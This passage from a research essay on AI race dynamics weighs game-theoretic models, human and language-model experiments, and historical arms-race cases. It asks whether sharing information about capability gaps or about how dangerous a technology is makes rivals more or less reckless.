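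With private information, states change their behaviour more slowly as decisiveness falls. A weak state never learns that it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks. In simulated races with *µ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9, public information was therefore safer than private information when *m* was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. Having no information was never riskier than having private information.

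The threshold of 6 is specific to that example, which is also a borderline case. If *m* grows without limit, Armstrong's formulas apply, and for these values they give a disaster risk of about 0.495 whether information is private or public. The penalty for openness therefore appears above 6 but fades away in extremely decisive races. With the same enmity and *µ* = 2, the penalty would remain, with a disaster risk of 0.38 under public information and 0.30 under private information.

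Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, because everyone knows how effort turns into results. They expect it to be low when developers are still searching among many ideas. By that reasoning, if AI advances mainly through more computing power, a known lead could be quite decisive. If the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet, a country slightly behind may not think it worth cutting safety to catch up.

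Decisiveness may also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results in physics journals. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4% of American GDP. The paper interprets this as a shift from a safe, uncertain race to a dangerous, decisive one. However, the United States had entered the war in December 1941, and that alone could explain much of the hurry. If that interpretation is right, the best time for rivals to compare capabilities is before anyone is sure how to build the technology.

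Roussel and colleagues' model of a race to superintelligence leads to similar conclusions. Each state can either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and both tend to race when neither is ahead, unless they consider a catastrophe very bad. Moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense. The models' agreement is weak evidence, though, because Roussel's model is also derived from Armstrong's.

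### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases, one for each combination of information and gap. The last is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The final column gives the authors' judgement of how much risk the lagging state took.

| Case | Information | Gap with the leader | Laggard's risk |
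|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM race | Private | Large | High |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| South African nuclear programme | Private | Small | Low |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

The paper presents the ICBM race as a case of a state that thinks it is behind and gambles. American estimates in the late 1950s did show a large Soviet lead, but the United States was ahead. The model does not allow for such a mistake, because even when capabilities are private information, each state knows the true range its rival's capability could fall in. The paper suggests that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race, but most of the American build-up came after Washington had learned the truth in 1961. That build-up was also mostly an accumulation of existing weapons, which the paper distinguishes from the races it sets out to explain, where states compete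 to develop a new technology.

The space race fits better. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite project low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The project then sped up, and after a failed attempt in December, the United States had a satellite in orbit by the end of January. A visible and narrow Soviet lead clearly made the Americans hurry. But Sputnik also showed them that they had underrated the Soviet programme, so they were correcting an error as well as discovering a close contest. The shared disaster that the model requires is also hard to find, since a rocket that explodes mostly harms the country that launched it. The authors concede that the overall risk was probably lower than in other races. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a reminder of the dangers, but that happened in 1986, long after Americans had reached the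 moon.

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had five more by 1990. The paper argues that nobody raced to respond because nobody knew how far the country had got. Secrecy may well have helped, but it is not obvious whom South Africa was racing. The paper names the two superpowers as its adversaries. They opposed the programme but already had enormous arsenals, so the gap was vast and they had no reason to compete with South Africa for a bomb. South Africa also chose secrecy over speed partly because it feared isolation or retaliation, which the model leaves out.

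The paper uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that states give up racing when everybody knows they are far behind. Argentina and Brazil had much of the technical ability to build a bomb and decided against it, while North Korea, which the paper describes as more hostile, went ahead. But the treaty also gives its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a state that breaks it risks severe international retaliation. The paper mentions both incentives and calls a race futile in any case. This case cannot show how much of the restraint came from knowing the gap and how much from these incentives.

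The table therefore shows how the model could apply to history, but it is a weak test of the model. The authors chose one case for each cell, and only the space race comes close to isolating the effect of learning that a rival is near.

### When a wide gap is the dangerous one

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a wide gap that everyone knows about makes the race safer, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes conditions under which such a gap makes the race more dangerous.

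Two states learn about a technology, moving through three levels of knowledge. In each period, both can see how much the other knows, and each decides whether to wait or deploy a version of the technology. A state at the third level can deploy safely. Below that level, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a higher risk of a disaster that harms both. It can reduce the risk by deploying a weaker version that it understands better. In one numerical example, the risk is 11% for a state's most powerful version and 1% for a version one level below its knowledge.

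Suppose the leader is at level two and the laggard at level one. The laggard can deploy only a level-one version, at a risk of 11%. If it reaches level two, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a risk of 1%. A laggard desperate enough to gamble while behind therefore becomes less dangerous when it catches up.

The laggard gambles on deploying its inferior version only if losing would be bad enough and that version is likely enough to settle the contest. Otherwise it waits, and catching up then makes the race more dangerous because both states deploy once they are equal. At the lowest levels of enmity, neither state deploys before reaching level three, and there is no risk. According to the paper, Britain would probably be unwilling to take such risks to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might be willing.

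The result holds only in part of the range examined, where the most powerful version is risky enough that evenly matched states would rather use a weaker one, but not so risky that a desperate state that is far behind would refuse it. Where the model allows several equilibria, the analysis uses the least dangerous one.

Another assumption probably explains most of the disagreement with Armstrong. In Stafford's model, the laggard's chance of success does not shrink as the leader pulls further ahead, while in Armstrong's, a laggard that is far behind has no chance. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that the race would look quite different if it ended once one side was far enough ahead. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a country with inferior systems could still win a decisive military or political advantage by using them first.

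Both states always know the gap in this model, so it does not compare secrecy with disclosure. It shows why news of a wide gap might fail to calm a rivalry. A government that learns it is well behind may give up, or it may use what it has while that could still make a difference. The paper suggests that outsiders could in theory make some races safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. It questions whether this is the best policy and suggests that reducing enmity may work better. In the model, greater enmity never makes a race safer.

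### Four assumptions behind the results

In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. Their model's results depend largely on four assumptions, and governments may be able to change whether some of them hold.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe Armstrong's model as a static game in which developers make once-and-for-all decisions. Emery-Xu's model is also static. A leader in either model cannot offer to slow down and then speed up again if the follower does not respond. Knowing the rival's position in these models therefore helps a state decide how much risk to take, but does not help it reward restraint.

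**Both models hold capability fixed.** States can trade safety for speed but cannot spend more to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that technology races are usually too short for a country to expand its budget greatly. But a government that learns it is behind may well try to spend more, as the United States did after Sputnik. Disclosure can also change capability directly by revealing the rival's methods. Soviet spying on the atomic bomb probably saved Moscow a year or two. A report that one country is six months ahead reveals much less than that country's designs would, though even knowing that something works can help a rival decide where to look.

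The models assume that both rivals know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, and the basic models also assume that they agree on how bad a disaster would be. The second assumption matters because the models measure enmity relative to the harm of a disaster. Suppose a state values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −1. Its enmity on Armstrong's scale is 0.5, since losing lies halfway between winning and disaster. If it comes to think that a disaster would be nine times as bad, at −9, its enmity falls to 0.1 even though it likes its rival no better. If both states change their minds in this way and *µ* is 2, the risk falls from 0.19 to 0.10 with private information and from 0.23 to 0.05 with public information. Openness, which was the riskier choice, therefore becomes the safer one.

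Differences of opinion about disaster have the reverse effect. In one extension of the Emery-Xu model, a state that cares a great deal about avoiding disaster still lowers its own safety when its rival cares less.

In Stafford's model, safety improvements can also make a race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above 20% there is one in which the leader waits too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, because states would start deploying a version they had previously held back.

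In all three models, rivals cannot make agreements, and each state does what is best for itself given what the other is doing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a race in which they can bargain. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries, much as nuclear powers offer peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb. Both sides must find the pact worth keeping without outside enforcement, and when the rewards of being first are high, whether it can work depends on the size of the gap between them. Governments that want such a bargain need at least a rough idea of that gap, so an estimate that would be dangerous in Armstrong's model could help rivals that are able to make a deal.

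## Experiments on racing when the rival's position is visible

The race models assume that each side makes its best choice, but real people might ignore a rival who pulls ahead, or overreact. Researchers have recently put people into a simulated AI race and learned a good deal about how they respond to a rival they can watch, but much less about whether being able to watch makes them race harder.

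### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

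Unsafe also paid slightly more in each round, but players who chose it risked losing everything, though only if they won or tied. That risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

A lead of half a step won the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum disaster risk of 60%, against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 103. The game is therefore as decisive as the race in Armstrong's model, but a disaster hurts only the winner who took the risk.

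After each round, each player could see the other's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Because no group raced without this information, the experiment cannot show whether sharing it makes a race safer or more dangerous.

The main analysis covers 338 participants and their 2,888 choices from the second round on, 58% of which were Unsafe. The researchers' main predictions, registered in advance, failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's taste for gambling, measured by a choice among six bets before the race, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant link.

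The researchers also tested the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was significant in a simple comparison. But they ran this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant after the analysis adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for partners influencing each other.

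### Copying the rival and falling behind

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns and found three. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind seemed more likely to choose it than players who were ahead, and players who chose it in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later. The table gives the estimates for the rival's last choice and for position from four versions of the analysis. A positive estimate means that Unsafe was more likely, and *p* is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect.

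| Analysis | Rival just chose Unsafe | Each step of lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.86 (*p* < 0.001) | +0.11 (*p* < 0.1) |
| Position combined with previous choices | 0.64 (*p* = 0.001) | −0.24 (*p* = 0.113) |
| The same, plus the player's first choice | 0.61 (*p* = 0.002) | −0.30 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Version registered in advance | 0.28 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.29 (*p* = 0.064) |

The evidence for copying is fairly good. The estimate in the third row implies that a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after the rival chose it. The effect is less than half as large in the registered version, which gives each pair its own baseline, but that baseline may absorb copying that began early and lasted. The researchers matched strangers at random, so partners' choices most likely moved together because the partners were responding to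 each other.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker, even though the paper takes its title from that claim. In the simple analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The expected effect appears only in the more complicated analyses, and it is significant at the 5% level in just one of them. Even there, it applies to pairs in which both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the same estimates imply that a bigger lead makes another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

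Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many of the leaders were inclined to race anyway, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns proves that one round's choice caused the next.

If the copying is real, seeing a rival's choices can encourage safe choices as well as unsafe ones in a race with repeated choices. A player who saw the rival choose Safe was more likely to choose Safe too. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu leave this out because each side chooses only once.

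### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on, repeats the game with language models as players. Copies of the same model raced each other, and the researchers compared their choices with those of the human participants. They also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts, including the rival's last choice, the maximum risk and the gap between the players. The table shows how often each player chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which fact was most useful for predicting its choices.

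| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano and the humans chose Unsafe about equally often, but the rival's last choice barely affected GPT-5.4-nano's next one. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people hardly distinguished between the two. The models were also more uniform than people. The researchers sorted all the players by their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player showed one of two.

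The researchers tested again whether falling behind leads to recklessness, this time in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When its instructions described it as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last, probably because the players that had taken the most risks were by then in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

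Hiding the rival's position from thousands of language models to see what changes would be cheap, but the results might not carry over to people. Instructing models to adopt a risk-seeking persona rather than a cautious one raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Models may also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. They didn't give this test to the models in the table, which may well do better.

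### Secrecy and surprise in Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators noticed over 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and, like real governments, they can keep their research or policies secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

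In the games, the technology companies almost always raced to advance as fast as they could when all research was public. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. It could learn from published research or by spying that the leader was close. In the race models, a side that is behind can only cut corners or give up, so the models leave out the danger that revealing a gap could provoke an attack.

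Secrecy also caused problems. Theft of algorithms or trained models was one of the most common events, and it often surprised the victims late in the game, when they discovered that their lead might be worthless. The facilitators noticed that building up military force tended to be less destabilising than building up hacking ability. They suggest this may be because teams have to build armies in public but can often develop hacking ability in secret.

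The games were not a controlled test of secrecy because the facilitators did not assign teams to play openly or in secret, and the teams that hid their work may have differed in other ways. Public research in the game both reveals who is ahead and gives rivals results they can use. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up their own impressions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked on AI or were training to do so, and may have expected a race from the start.

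### Experiments that do hide the rival

Outside AI, a few experiments have varied what players know about each other. Abbink (2019) is the closest to an arms race. Players spent money on weapons in each round, and the player with more weapons could pay to strike the other, destroying almost all of the victim's ability to earn. Deterrence worked better when players could not observe each other's weapons, perhaps because nobody could be sure of having more. A balance of power also helped prevent strikes, which suggests that a close contest is less dangerous when the main worry is an attack than when both sides are hurrying to be first. However, the finding is about whether players struck, and an AI race could be reckless even if neither side attacked.

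*Feedback and Incentives* (Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval, 2009) comes closer to the question of cutting corners, although its experiment was about pay at work. In the experiment, 208 students in Lyon added up sets of four two-digit numbers for 20 minutes. In one version, students competed in pairs for €17 and the loser got nothing. Students in some pairs never saw their rival's score during the contest, others saw it once, halfway through, and others saw it all the time.

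Seeing the rival's score did not make students work harder, but it made the losers more careless. Wrong answers were 12.5% of the losers' work when they could not see the rival's score and 20.4% when they always could. Students who were behind almost never gave up. The average gap between winner and loser doubled, from about 15 correct answers to 30, while the winners did about as well either way.

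The losers' extra mistakes look like the pattern that race models predict for a laggard, but they probably have a different cause. The losers did not submit more answers, so they weren't trading accuracy for speed. They also made more mistakes when each student was paid for their own correct answers, with no prize to win. Stress or embarrassment would explain both results, and it's unclear whether either would affect a ministry or a laboratory in the same way. Eriksson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students ran races either side by side or separately. Their times were about the same, but fewer dropped out when they ran separately.

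*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports related laboratory tests of a model in which states send reassuring signals about their intentions. The signals moved players in the direction the model predicted, but players cooperated less often than predicted, and reassurance depended heavily on how much they initially trusted each other. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey in which Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27% with one message and changed little with the others. The messages made different arguments but did not give people different estimates of China's strength.

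### The missing experiment

A direct test could adapt the game that Fernández Domingos and Han used. The researchers would give each player a random head start, so that being ahead no longer depended on having been reckless. They would make a disaster cost both players their earnings, as the race models assume. They would assign pairs at random to one of three versions. In the first, each player would know their own head start and the range the rival's could fall in. In the second, each would also learn the rival's head start privately, but not whether the rival had learned theirs. In the third, both would see both head starts on the same screen and know that the other could see them.

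Comparing the first version with the third would show the effect of a shared assessment, while comparing the second with the third would show whether it matters that each side knows the other knows, as we would expect from the stag hunt. The first round would give the cleanest evidence, because nobody would yet be reacting to the rival's choices.

Each version would need both close and lopsided pairs. If openness makes close contests more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, as Armstrong's model predicts, an average over all pairs could show no effect. The experiment would also need at least 900 participants, about twice as many as Fernández Domingos and Han recruited. The 10% and 60% groups in the original game differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and reliably detecting a difference of that size takes roughly 150 people per group, or more if partners influence each other. Three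 versions, each with close and lopsided pairs, would make six groups.

A fourth version could test how players respond when exaggerated estimates are corrected. Players would start with a rough estimate of the rival's position that they knew might be too high or too low, and some pairs would learn the true positions after a few rounds. Researchers could then see whether players who had overestimated the rival slowed down or kept racing out of habit. A fifth could borrow from *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984), in which players could ask to inspect each other's weapons and could refuse a request. Real inspections also usually require the consent of the government being inspected.

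## Agreeing on how dangerous the technology is

Rivals can also compare estimates of how dangerous the technology is. In the RAND game, raising the shared cost of racing from 1 to 4 turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Two governments that agreed the danger was high might therefore find restraint worthwhile even if they learned nothing about each other's laboratories. But a joint study could also conclude that the danger is modest.

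### How much danger it takes to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI developers to slow down and give safety research time to catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. That month Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which analyzes when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

Their model has two developers, each of which can work at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes research on controlling AI and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced developer is level with safety or behind it. Once it moves ahead, both developers face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens. During a pause, existing systems stay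 risky until safety catches up.

Each developer's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, each one's profit grows at *α* − *β*.

The risk takes the form of a hazard, or a rate of disaster. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of avoiding disaster for one unit of time is e^(−0.9), or 41%. Because the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the safety line exactly as rewarding as it is under the changing one. They compare this number with two cutoffs:

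lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)*α*.

The cutoffs measure how much profit growth a developer loses by slowing down. A developer that drops from full speed to the speed of safety gives up 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time. If it slows down alone, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival slows down too, it recovers (1 − *g*)*β* of that loss. Slowing down is worthwhile for a developer when the hazard it avoids is greater than the profit growth it gives up.

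With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows each developer's earnings as a multiple of its initial profit rate, if both start level with safety and discount future profits at a rate of 3.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

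At a hazard of 0.3, either developer can guarantee itself a payoff of 0.43 by racing, whatever the other does, so no promise or threat can sustain permanent pacing. More complicated arrangements are harder to rule out, and at this hazard the proof that racing is the only possible outcome requires a discount rate above 4.7. At a hazard of 1.2, a developer with a small lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

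At 0.9 both developers prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Suppose the leader is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. It gets 0.345 by racing. If it slows down until the rival catches up, it gets 0.370 if the rival then paces too and 0.340 if the rival races on. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace too. With a lead of 0.2, the chance must be at least 48%. With a lead of 0.3, the leader should race even if it is certain the rival would pace. A wide gap can therefore prevent an agreement here, although it made the race safer in Armstrong's model.

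### What a joint study would have to find

If one unit of time is a decade, profits grow by about 10% a year when both developers race. Constant hazards of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2 then correspond to a 26%, 59% and 70% chance of disaster within ten years of racing. A joint study that put the chance at 26% would therefore support racing, although most people would find that risk alarming.

This is because these developers lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to others. A government that cares about its citizens' lives should need less persuading than a firm, unless it fears defeat by its rival more than a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they do not model states.

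A study could also change behaviour by showing that safety is improving quickly. If *g* is 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.3 is now high enough to rule out permanent racing. The cutoffs fall because a developer gives up little by keeping to the speed of safety when safety moves almost as fast as the developer can.

However, a warning may come too late. With a constant hazard of 0.9 per decade, two developers who are level with each other stop and wait only if they are no more than about seven months of full-speed work ahead of safety. If they are further ahead, waiting means giving up too much growth and staying exposed for too long, so both keep racing even though they know the danger.

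The model assumes that both developers know the hazard, so applying it to two governments with different estimates is an inference. Suppose one government puts the hazard at 1.2 and the other at 0.3. The second expects to gain by racing and will not join a slowdown. The first may still slow down while it has a lead, but once the second catches up, it can push capability past safety on its own and put both at risk. A joint study that moved both estimates to 0.9 would make pacing possible for the first time, while one that moved both to 0.3 would remove the only reason either government had to be careful.

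Even if the governments agreed on a figure of 0.9, that would not determine which of the two outcomes occurred. Each would still need to expect the other to slow down, and to see in good time whether it had.

### A moratorium in each state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result for states that choose between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The cost of a catastrophe, *C*, is measured on the same scale and can be far greater than 1. A third quantity, *σ*, measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The appendix to their paper gives formulas for the values of *C* at which a state's best choice changes. For two level states, with *B* = 0.15/*σ*, they become:

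- A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*))/2 − 1.
- Pausing is best even against a racing rival if *C* is at least (0.85 × *W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1)/2 − 1.

| Uncertainty *σ* | Winner's advantage *W* | Racing only if *C* is below | Pausing only if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In the first row, a state will keep to a mutual pause only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and it will pause alone only if it thinks a catastrophe is almost nine times as bad.

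A leader may pause while a laggard races even when the two agree on the danger. Suppose the values are those in the first row, except that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If both put *C* at 3, the leader would pause and the laggard would race, whatever the other did. Evenly matched states with the same estimate could have paused together.

The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about uncontrolled AI is growing. It cites open letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These are good evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence about *C*, which depends on how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to its rival. A government can sign a declaration without deciding that. The model also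 assumes that both states know *C*, and the paper leaves differing beliefs to future work.

### The scientists of 1946

Rival governments have occasionally asked their scientists for a joint finding. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. Its twelve members included the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union. By the end of July, delegates could not agree on either an American or a Soviet plan, and they asked a committee of scientists, one from each member country, whether effective control was possible.

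The scientists met almost daily in August, finished their report by the end of the month and adopted it unanimously on 26 September. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), they found no basis in the available facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible". They thought safeguards at uranium mines would not be too difficult, and they singled out plants that make concentrated nuclear fuel for special attention because that fuel could be used directly in bombs. The Soviet member voted in favour but added that the committee had had "limited and incomplete" information, which made most of its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional".

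The report helped for a time. The delegates agreed unanimously to work out the safeguards needed at each stage from the mine to the reactor, and they met about twice a week through the autumn to do so. But the scientists had reached agreement by leaving politics out, and wrote that they were not discussing whether control was politically feasible. In December the delegates could not agree on whether a country that broke the treaty could use a veto to escape punishment. The Soviet representative took no part in discussing the final draft. The talks continued for three more years, and by the time the six permanent members of the commission reported fundamental differences in October 1949, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

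This is reasonable evidence that scientists from rival states can agree quickly on a technical question, even one closely tied to weapons. It is a poor test of whether agreement on danger slows a race, because the committee studied whether control could work, and everyone on the commission already accepted that atomic bombs were dangerous. The Soviet Union also had a particular reason to keep going, since a freeze would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to build an atomic bomb.

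### Nuclear winter

Studies of nuclear winter in the 1980s came closer to a joint finding about danger. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities would block the sun after a nuclear war. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war would cut sunlight in the northern middle latitudes by more than 95% for over a week and keep land temperatures below freezing for about three months. If they were right, a country that launched a large first strike might destroy itself even if nobody fired back.

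Soviet scientists reported similar results in 1983, and the press treated them as independent confirmation. The CIA's secret assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), found that the Soviet work came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. The leading Soviet researcher, Vladimir Aleksandrov, had studied climate models in the United States and ran a simplified version of one in the Soviet Union. When two countries reach the same result with the same model, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

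The assessment nonetheless concluded that Soviet leaders probably had "essentially the same scientific basis" for understanding the problem as American leaders. A senior Soviet scientist said he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. Yet the American analysts expected no change in Soviet weapons programmes as a result of this research alone, because the evidence was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own forces in response. The second reason is the stag hunt problem, in which even a government that believes the warning will wait for evidence that its rival believes it too.

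The assessment also suggested that a government may resist a finding that conflicts with its plans. Soviet strategy relied on massive strikes, so Soviet officials would probably demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof". In public, however, they insisted that nuclear winter was certain and blamed the arms race on Washington, while Soviet scientists privately admitted large uncertainties. The analysts expected Soviet officials to refuse joint research because they had already declared the matter settled. These are a rival's judgements about Soviet motives, and the assessment acknowledges that nobody in Washington knew what Soviet leaders privately thought.

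The American government also took nuclear winter seriously. In a February 1984 chart published by the National Security Archive (2022), the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency described the effect of smoke as "atmospheric trauma". But people used the findings to support policies they already favoured. According to Rueter and Kalil's *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, hawks argued for modernised weapons and missile defences, while doves argued for arms control. Defence secretary Weinberger's *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985) discussed missile defence, nuclear modernisation and arms reductions among the policy implications.

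The best evidence that the findings influenced leaders is their own statements. In February 1985 Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and said reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no winner "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power the following month, had testified that the idea increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. In The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016), the journalist Andrew Revkin says Gorbachev embraced the idea and Reagan "talked about it a little bit".

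The two countries then cut their arsenals. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the end of the century, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their shorter- and intermediate-range land-based missiles. But these events can be explained well without nuclear winter. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, portrays Gorbachev as morally revolted by nuclear weapons and not very interested in technical details, which makes it less likely that a climate model changed his mind. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, interviewed officials from Reagan's administration and concluded that they had listened to critics of the arms race. Nuclear winter was one of the critics' arguments, so it may have had some influence through them.

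The timing is also evidence against a strong effect. The science looked most alarming in 1983 and 1984, when neither side was cutting its arsenal. By the time of the cuts, better models had produced a milder forecast, closer to a "nuclear autumn". The finding probably strengthened the convictions of leaders who already wanted to disarm, but there is little sign that it persuaded others.

### A warning can advertise the weapon

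Scientists who describe how terrible a weapon would be also describe how powerful it is. On 19 October 1945 *The Times* of London reported that the physicist Marcus Oliphant thought it was now possible to build a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan. Five days later, such a bomb was among the subjects that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, had ordered a physicist to ask Niels Bohr about. Bohr was a Danish scientist who had worked on the American project. The question shows that Moscow wanted to know whether such a bomb could work, though the timing does not prove that the newspaper report prompted it.

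The argument surfaced within the American government after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that he believed his memorandum to his fellow members of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had started it. The commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super".

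The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort to build the hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed making the attempt. Six wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb. They argued that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that there was no inherent limit to its destructive power. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

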